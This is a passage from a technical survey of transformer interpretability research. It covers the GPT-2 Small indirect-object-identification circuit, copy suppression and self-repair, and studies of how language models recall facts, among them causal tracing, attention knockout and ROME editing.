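This experiment measures something different from Neo and colleagues' attribution score. The induction heads are in layers 5 and 6 and the neuron is in layer 11, so the heads may influence the neuron through many other components. Stolfo and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the heads produce a general signal that a repetition has occurred and that the entropy neurons respond to it, but they had not traced the full path.

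Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested entropy neurons on prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can answer "France" from memory or copy "Italy" from the prompt. In Phi-1.5, replacing the activations of 12 entropy neurons with their averages increased copying slightly. Of the answers that had matched neither source, 2.5% changed to the copied one, compared with 0.3% when the researchers removed random neurons. Of the answers from memory, 0.4% changed, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The paper reports rates of 2% to 6.2% for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B.

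Small numbers are expected here, because an entropy neuron mostly leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged and this test recorded only the top answer. The test shows that these neurons can occasionally switch a close decision to the answer from memory, but it would miss most of their effect on confidence.

### Neurons that switch heads off

Influence also runs from neurons to heads, by way of the first token, where idle heads put most of their weight. In the median head of GPT-2 Medium, what the head writes from that token is about 19 times smaller than its average for other tokens, so attending there nearly silences it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that control this. If $k_1$ is the head's key at the first token, the score

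$$w_{\text{out},u}\, W_Q \cdot k_1$$

estimates how much neuron $u$ increases the head's attention to that token when it is active.

They tested one high-scoring pair, neuron 3594 in layer 4 and head 0 in layer 5, by deleting the neuron's contribution from the head's input. The head then attended less to the first token and wrote a larger vector where the neuron had been active. Attribution scores such as Neo and colleagues' cannot reveal this kind of control because they are based on what each head wrote on a given prompt. If a head is inactive on half of a neuron's prompts, an earlier neuron may have suppressed it.

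## Choosing a name in GPT-2 Small

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". One way to find the answer is to detect that "John" occurs twice, rule it out and output the other name. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traces how GPT-2 Small does this with 26 attention heads. The paper's name for the task, indirect object identification, is also used in courses such as ARENA.

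Their prompts came from 15 templates, filled with single-token names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong one's on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, and most of the rest went to other words. This may explain why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on its own prompts, if it counted an answer as correct only when the right name was the model's top prediction.

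For contrast, Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". They used activations from these prompts as replacements in path patching, which changes what one component passes to another, and averaged the activations for use in ablation. The averages keep information about the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but lose the information about which name occurs twice.

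The researchers worked backwards from the logits, but the table follows the information forwards. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from 0.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | A copy of "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | The position of the first "John" |
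| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | The position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | A signal that turns later heads away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Varies | Usually a higher logit for the attended name |

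The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here "John". The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* mentions 28 heads, but the paper lists these 26.

### Detecting the repeated name

The previous-token heads copy "John" to the position of "went". At the second "John", the induction heads match the current name with that copy and attend to "went". The duplicate-token heads also detect the repeated name, but more directly, by attending from the second "John" to the first.

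Path patching supported each step. Replacing the contribution of heads 2.2 and 4.11 to the induction heads' keys at "went" lowered the logit difference. These two heads also have the highest previous-token scores on random text. Path patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads then identified duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. The other three heads in these two classes act through the S-inhibition heads' keys and have less distinct attention patterns. For example, head 5.8's attention weight on "went" is below 0.1.

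An induction head would ordinarily raise the logit of "went" here, but later heads in this circuit use its output as a pointer to the first "John". To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from prompts in which the repeated name was in a different position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as making the same change to the S-inhibition heads' output. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The heads therefore seem to mainly pass on the position of the repeated name's first occurrence, though the researchers did not establish how the induction heads encode it.

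### Steering attention away from "John"

The S-inhibition heads carry the pointer to the last position, "to". They attend from there to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51, and their output changes the name-mover heads' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched this path for all four heads at once, the name-mover heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads write two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position. The researchers separated them by taking the heads' outputs from prompts with the names changed, the positions swapped, or both. The resulting logit difference was approximately

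$$\Delta \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the prompt. With the position inverted and the name unchanged, the formula predicts −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, which means that the model preferred "John". The position signal is more than twice as strong as the name signal. It is probably relative, because adding words at the start of the prompt left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 instead of 3.56).

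### Writing the answer and writing against it

Path patching directly to the logits found the three name-mover heads. Replacing their direct contributions with those from the three-name prompts greatly reduced the logit difference. The heads give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attend to either name, the more they raise its logit.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the name mover heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and passed it through each head's OV circuit. The name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

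In the same experiment, patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. They pass the copying test 98% of the time when the sign of their OV output is reversed. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative heads protect the model from large losses when it is confidently wrong.

### Why removing a head can have so little effect

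When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads normally write most of the answer. Other heads then promoted the right name more, and the negative heads suppressed it less. Head 10.7 even began to promote it. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

Suppose one head normally adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 2.5, but only when the first head is removed. Removing the first head lowers the difference by 0.5, removing only the backup changes nothing, and removing both lowers it by 3. Ablating one head at a time could therefore make both heads seem unimportant.

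After the removal, Wang and colleagues repeated path patching to the logits and kept the eight heads with the largest effects that did not already belong to another class. They chose the cut-off, an effect of 2%, arbitrarily. Of these eight "backup name-mover heads", four behave much like ordinary name-mover heads and two attend equally to both names. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John", while head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

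Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot be backups in the full sense, because their outputs cannot respond to the removal of the name-mover heads. Two of the name-mover heads are also in layer 9, and the third is in a later layer. If the measured effects of 9.0 and 9.7 changed, later MLPs or the final normalisation must have caused the change.

Patching one head at a time has a related problem. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared two directions of patching. Write $Y(r, m)$ for the logit difference when the model runs on prompt $r$ and one head's output comes from prompt $m$. With $c$ for the clean prompt and $d$ for the corrupted one, the two effects are

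$$E_{\text{corrupt}} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,d), \qquad E_{\text{restore}} = Y(d,c) - Y(d,d).$$

Corrupting a head in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted run give different results when the head's effect depends on the rest of the model. Corrupting a backup head in a clean run has little effect because the name-mover heads still work. Restoring a duplicate-token or previous-token head in a corrupted run also has little effect, because later heads still lack other information they need. Each test therefore misses heads that the other can detect.

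How much this matters depends on the contrasting prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.919 when the contrasting prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation fell to 0.15.

### What the MLPs contribute

The circuit consists only of attention heads, but it runs with every MLP intact. Removing the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference, which fits its general role in preparing token representations. Removing any other single MLP leaves the model performing well, but when Wang and colleagues removed all the MLPs after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1.

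The later MLPs are therefore necessary as a group. They may convert the heads' outputs into a form that later heads can use, compensate for one another when only one is missing, or just keep the residual stream close to its normal state. Wang and colleagues did not determine which, so the circuit explains how information moves between positions much better than how the model processes it at each position.

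### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues asked how well the circuit works when everything outside it is ablated. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ the circuit's. The first test, faithfulness, requires a small gap between them:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46.$$

The circuit therefore keeps 87% of the full model's 3.56. A simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads differed from the full model by only 0.1. By this measure alone, the simpler circuit is the better explanation, even though it omits heads that clearly affect the answer.

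Completeness is a harder test. It requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when one removes the same set of heads $K$ from both:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \ \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C.$$

If the model has a backup that the circuit omits, removing the main heads will damage the circuit much more than the model. The full circuit did well when $K$ was a random set or an entire class of heads, but the simpler circuit did not. There are too many sets to test all of them, so Wang and colleagues also searched for bad cases by adding one head at a time to $K$. They found sets with a gap as large as 3.09, almost the size of the original logit difference. One of these sets contained heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, which come from three different classes. The simpler circuit did about equally badly in this search.

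Minimality asks whether each head $v$ is needed. For every head, there should be some set $K$ whose removal makes the head's effect visible:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \ \text{ should be large.}$$

Every head changed the circuit's logit difference by at least 1% of the original difference, although some barely reached that level. With the other three S-inhibition heads gone, for example, removing 8.10 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Removing backup head 11.9 lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41.

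Because the minimality test uses an absolute value, a head can also pass if removing it raises the difference. With the other two name-mover heads gone, removing head 9.6 raised it from 1.91 to 2.11. The test shows that each head has some effect, but not always the one its class name suggests.

### Copy suppression in ordinary text

Head 10.7 looks like a mistake on this task because it consistently lowers the logit of the correct name. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the head on OpenWebText, a recreation of GPT-2's training data. When the text is "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" in the text and lowers that word's logit, which makes the correct "war" more likely.

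McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. Earlier components predict a word that is already in the text, the head attends to that word, and the head then lowers the word's logit. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its benefit to the model. About 80% of the sample met all three conditions.

The head's weights support the same description. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. The QK circuit compares the token that the model is predicting with the tokens in the text. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best match for a predicted token is that same token. These calculations use each token's vector after the first MLP.

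To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers removed everything else it does. They kept only its output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those same tokens' logits. Let $D$ be the average distance between the normal predictions and those after an ablation, measured by KL divergence. Then

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{whole direct effect removed}}} = 0.769.$$

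Copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the predictions. Restricting only which positions the head could use preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained behaviour is in what the head writes. The study also does not predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act.

The result changes how to interpret the original circuit, because head 10.7 has no special role in choosing names. It lowers the score for "Mary" because the name-mover heads have just predicted a word that is already in the sentence. It also suppresses the continuation of repeated random sequences, and ranks first among the heads in GPT-2 Small on this measure too. The head makes the model less confident overall, much as entropy neurons do through a different mechanism, but McDougall and colleagues could not say whether it forms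 for that reason.

### What compensates for the missing heads

Copy suppression also explains part of self-repair. Without the name-mover heads, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's share of the repair as

$$\frac{y_k - x_k}{\sum_m (y_m - x_m)},$$

where $x_k$ and $y_k$ are its direct contributions to the logit difference before and after the name-mover heads are removed. The two negative heads accounted for 39%.

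When the name-mover heads are missing, the backup heads attend more to the name being copied and raise its logit. Removing the direction that predicts "Mary" from the name-mover heads' contribution to the backup heads' queries changed most of the backup heads very little, so the signal that controls them is mostly not the prediction of "Mary" itself.

Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for at least this form of self-repair.

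Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, questioned whether "repair" is the right word at all. They changed the signal from name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 gradually instead of removing it. On their scale, $\lambda = 1$ is the normal signal, 0 favours neither name and −1 favours the wrong one. For each later head $r$, they fitted a straight line to its contribution to the right answer:

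$$E_r(\lambda) = b_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The contributions of seven of the ten testable heads rose linearly as the name-mover signal fell. For head 10.7, the slope was −0.89, so its contribution rises by 0.89 as the signal falls from normal to neutral. If a head switched on only when the name-mover heads failed, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the seven heads already oppose the name-mover signal in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases this opposition.

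This is convincing for head 10.7, where it agrees with the earlier work on copy suppression. The evidence is weaker for backup heads. The next steepest slope was only −0.13, and heads 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded, though both are on Wang and colleagues' list of backups. One of the seven heads that fitted, 11.6, is not on that list. The experiment also left name-mover head 10.0 free to respond, so it does not reproduce the original experiment, which removed all three name-mover heads.

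### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% faithfulness score comes from one way of ablating the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues had specified connections between heads but ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the token positions in the circuit, the median score was well above 100%. Using activations from individual three-name prompts instead of averages generally lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position. The score also depended on which name came first.

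The order of averaging also affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave much higher scores. Individual prompts varied so widely that the circuit could match the model on average but be far off on many of them.

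These results make the 87% figure hard to interpret, since no single choice of ablation is clearly correct, but they do not show that the circuit is wrong. A stricter faithfulness target can also require a much larger circuit. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a standard model needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness on this task, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%.

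### When both names occur twice

If the model rules out repeated names, it should do worse when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the difference was 3.64, so the added length did not cause the drop.

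The model still does better than the simple rule predicts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the original circuit on similar prompts, and the circuit scored higher than the full model.

| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
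| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The ablation itself caused the high scores. It blocked every path into the duplicate-token heads except the one from the second "John", so they could detect only the repetition of "John". In the full model, these heads also detect the repetition of "Mary", and some S-inhibition heads then divide their attention between the two names.

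Nainani and colleagues restored the paths from the later occurrences of "Mary". This added 10 connections to the original 110 when there were two occurrences, and 20 when there were three. With the same 26 heads, the expanded circuits reached about 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. The original study had therefore found heads that the model uses more widely, but its connections were too specific to the template. How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. It does better when the right name comes first, and head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name comes first.

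### Other models and other training runs

The route through the second "John" and the last position seems to exist in other models too. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) identified a small set of directions at each of these two positions in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. Changing the activations along these directions reversed the answer in all six models. In GPT-2 Small, removing the directions at the second "John" was enough to bring performance close to chance. In the other five models, this required removing the directions at both positions, and removing only one set left much of the ability intact.

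The heads themselves are less consistent. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs they could replace with those from another prompt to change the answer. This set leaves out the earlier heads that detect the repetition, so it is much smaller than the 26-head circuit. They tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 Small and in five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed.

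All six models chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. GPT-2 Small needed three heads to carry the answer, while the other five needed two. With a stricter threshold of 95% success, even among the five models trained in the same way, some needed two heads and others three. In one of them, the number rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training.

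## Recalling a fact about a named subject

Unlike the name task, where the model only has to choose the answer from the prompt, completing "Beats Music is owned by" requires the model to get the answer, "Apple", from its weights. Researchers studying this kind of recall began with MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. They then had to study attention because the subject's name appears at one position and the model predicts the answer at another.

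### MLPs as key-value memories

When Geva and colleagues studied neurons in 2020, they compared an MLP to a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. Leaving out constants, an ungated MLP computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = f\big(x K^{\top}\big)\, V.$$

A neuron's input vector is its key, a row of $K$, and its output vector is its value, the matching row of $V$. The formula resembles attention with $f$ in place of softmax. An attention head computes its keys and values from the current text, but an MLP's are fixed weights, so they can hold what the model learned in training.

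This does not mean that each fact has its own neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the whole layer promoted most was not the top token of any single neuron.

### Causal tracing and its two sites

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the places where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with noise. They first ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and stored its activations. They then added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer, "Seattle". In a third run they kept the noise but restored one clean vector $h$. The indirect effect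 of that vector is

$$\text{IE} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise},\ h \text{ restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. When Meng and colleagues instead restored MLP outputs at this token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring late layers at the prompt's last token also had a strong effect, and attention mattered more there.

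A further test restored a clean vector at the subject's last token while holding the MLPs above it to their noisy outputs. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then lost its effect, so those vectors had been acting through the MLPs. Freezing attention in the same way did not cause this loss. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall properties of the subject and that attention in high layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

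Causal tracing shows where a clean vector can restore the correct answer, but not when attention moves the information or whether it moves all the stored information about the subject or only the property in question. The method also leaves out the relation, here "is in downtown", because the noise is applied only to the subject.

### Attention knockout

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings et al., 2023) tests the movement of information between positions with attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another. The method sets the attention score for that pair of positions to $-\infty$, as the causal mask does for later positions, in every head of several neighbouring layers. The softmax then scales up the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. If a head gave three positions weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking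 the first changes the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. The head therefore still produces an output, and knockout measures the combined effect of removing one position's contribution and increasing the others.

The study covered GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. It tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation first and the subject later. This order held whether the relation came before or after the subject in the sentence.

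Part of the 60% is unrelated to the fact, because the subject is often at the start of the prompt and blocking the first position hurts these models whatever token is there. When the first position was left open, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%, and the two peaks remained.

Even with knockout, the last position may still read information about the subject from another position that received it in an earlier layer. Blocking attention across a window of layers reduces this leakage but does not rule it out.

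### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

The first of the three steps is enrichment, in which the model adds information about the subject to the vector at its last token. To measure this, Geva and colleagues converted the vector into a ranking of the vocabulary, as in the logit lens. They then calculated the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. In GPT-2 XL, this share was 4.1% for the average of the subject's token embeddings. For the vector at the last subject token, it rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, far higher than at other positions.

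Most of this came from early MLPs. Cancelling the updates from ten consecutive early MLP layers at that token lowered the score by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates lowered it by less than 30%. For "Beats Music", one active neuron in layer 20 promotes "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "cloud", among other tokens. So "Apple" is one of many associations, and nothing yet marks it as the owner of Beats Music.

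In the second step, the relation reaches the last position. A gradient-based analysis of "Beats Music is owned by" estimated how much each position's vector mattered at each layer. "Owned" mattered only in the first few layers, after which the last position seemed to contain its information. The subject's positions stayed important much longer, on average until about two-thirds of the way through the model.

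Attention sublayers then extract the answer. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever an attention sublayer's output at the last position, taken alone, ranked the model's final answer first. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for MLP sublayers. In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention sublayers' extraction rate to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the relation words lowered it to 31.5%.

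Extraction depends on the earlier enrichment. When the researchers gave later attention layers the subject's vectors from an early layer, extraction fell by up to half. Doing the same at the other positions had a weaker effect. For almost a third of GPT-2 XL's correct answers, no attention sublayer ranked the answer first. In those cases, several smaller contributions may have combined to produce the answer, which this measure would miss.

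### What the heads add

The attention heads select from the information they read, rather than only carrying it. At the moment of extraction, the answer's average rank was about 1,000 at the subject's position and 1 in the attention output. If the heads only carried information, the answer should already have ranked near the top at the subject's position.

Some OV circuits link names directly to answers. Geva and colleagues calculated the same kind of token table used to test induction heads for copying, and checked whether a token in the subject's name promoted the answer. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among the ten tokens that some head promoted most for a token in the name. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in upper layers.

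The subject "iPod Classic" illustrates both halves of the process. In layer 25, its vector favours general product words such as "Edition", "Series" and "Mini". By layer 35 it favours "iPod", "Bluetooth" and "Apple". In layer 37, head 3 maps the token "iPod" to "Apple", along with "Macintosh" and "MacBook".

Geva and colleagues conclude that attention weights store facts too. Their examples suggest that this knowledge is often general. For Philippus van Limborch, a head links "van" to "Amsterdam", which is a sensible guess from a Dutch name rather than knowledge about this person in particular. The calculation also only approximates what the head does, because it uses plain token embeddings, whereas the head reads a vector that the MLPs have enriched.

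### Several partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how heads combine in Pythia-2.8B, using a small set of handwritten prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They split each head's direct contribution to the answer into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. They called a head a subject head or a relation head if the corresponding part was more than ten times as large as the other, and a mixed head otherwise.

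Subject heads promote properties of the subject, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads promote many possible answers to the relation, such as "Italy" and "Spain", regardless of the subject. MLPs at the last position also promote many countries without favouring the right one. These invented logits show how the right answer can win even though no single source identifies it:

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
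|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| MLPs at the last position | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The subject heads alone do not separate "Italy" from "Rome", and the other two sources do not separate "Italy" from "Spain". Adding the contributions of all three and applying softmax over these tokens gives "Italy" a probability of about 0.82.

This changes the account of the third step, because the relation does not fully determine what the heads extract. A subject head that reads out sports still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The relation can influence such heads through their attention patterns, but much of the selection happens when the contributions add up. As in the name task, a logit difference between two possible answers would not show most of what the relation heads do.

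Mixed heads read from both the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens, and in many of them even the information from the relation's tokens favours the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues attribute this to subject information that has spread to those tokens, though they did not study the spread rigorously. The spread may also explain why some extraction still occurs when knockout blocks attention to the subject.

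### Joining the parts of a name

Enrichment itself needs attention whenever a name has more than one token. "Jordan" alone does not identify a basketball player, and without attention an MLP at that position gets no information about "Michael". In its *Fact Finding* study, Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced this earlier stage in Pythia-2.8B. They asked the model which sport each of 1,500 athletes played. The answer was always baseball, basketball or American football, and they included only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

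They simplified the model piece by piece and checked how often it still chose the right sport:

- In layers 0 and 1, attention brings the tokens of the name together at its last position. For two-token names, the result is close to a sum of two vectors, one for the first name and one for the surname. Each vector depends on the token's place in the name, so "Duncan" as a first name differs from "Duncan" as a surname.
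- The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn this combination into a vector from which a linear calculation can read the sport. Attention from layer 2 onwards contributes little to the lookup.
- Head 20 in layer 16 reads out the sport. Replacing everything from that layer on with a linear classifier built from the head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%.

Accuracy with that classifier was still 85% when attention from layer 2 onwards was replaced by its average and the computation stopped after layer 6. Including more MLPs raised it to up to 94%. The lookup also worked almost as well when the input was the name alone. The model therefore retrieves the sport before it processes any request for it, as the enrichment account predicts.

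The readout involves more than one attention head. Head 20 attends from the end of the prompt to the name, but it also writes the sport into the residual stream at the name's own position. Several later heads then move that output to the end of the prompt, which is an example of value composition.

The team did not work out how the five MLPs perform the lookup, so the study is much more specific about how attention supplies the MLPs and reads their output than about the lookup itself. It also covers only one type of fact, with three possible answers, and the filtering may have kept some athletes whose sport the model had guessed.

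### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to design an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats an MLP's output matrix $W$ as a memory. It takes the MLP's average hidden activations at the subject's last token as the key $k$, then searches for an output $v$ that makes the model give the new answer. With vectors as columns, the new matrix is

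$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k},$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying by $k$ gives $W'k = v$, so the subject now retrieves the new value. The factor $C^{-1}$ limits the change to other stored values.

In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new, false answer more likely than the true one on essentially all the edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the true answer was more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best around layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the MLPs at that site store facts.

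Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) objected in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the agreement between tracing and editing exists only on average. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with a strong tracing effect for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

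One reason may be that ROME works almost equally well at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for causal tracing to explain. At those layers, it achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. But results were similar when Hase and colleagues scored the edits on paraphrases or similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt. Even in the last case, which closely resembles causal tracing, the tracing effect explained only about 3% more of the variation.

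Hase and colleagues themselves give the best reply, which is that causal tracing shows where a run of the model carries information, while editing depends on where a change can alter the answer. Every layer writes to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. ROME might then insert a new fact that outweighs the old one without removing it, a possibility that Chughtai and colleagues also mention. Tracing was still useful for finding the right token position, because ROME works better at the subject's last token than elsewhere.

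This reply seems right, but it weakens the original argument. A successful edit shows that a layer can control an answer, not that the answer was stored there. Attention knockout calls for the same caution, because it identifies the route information takes but doesn't directly show which weights to change.

Edits also work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". This fits a lookup that starts from the subject's name. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from later tests that edits can also fail on natural questions, in freely generated answers and after many successive edits.

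### Results on newer models

The main dispute about newer models concerns the role of early attention. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts that the models answered correctly. In GPT and Llama models, early MLPs at the subject's last token usually had the largest effect. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention at that token had a notably large effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store many facts in attention.

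Their other tests gave inconsistent results. In the layers where the tracing effect was most concentrated, they fixed either the attention or the MLP outputs at their noisy values, as Meng and colleagues had done. The table shows how much this reduced the tracing effect.

| Model | Attention held | MLPs held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
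| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, MLPs matter far more in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a blocked attention layer, so they also set attention updates at the subject's last token to zero over five layers at a time. In the Qwen-based models, removing early attention this way greatly reduced the number of relevant words the models predicted. However, Llama 3.2 3B showed a similar drop, so the difference does not correspond exactly to model family.

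The athlete study suggests another explanation. If early attention joins the parts of a name, removing it would prevent recall even if every fact were stored in the MLPs. Models that split names into tokens differently could then depend on early attention to different degrees. Choe and colleagues raise tokenisation as a possible cause but leave the question open. Their advice to edit attention in Qwen models therefore seems premature, especially since tracing poorly predicted the best layer to edit in GPT-J.

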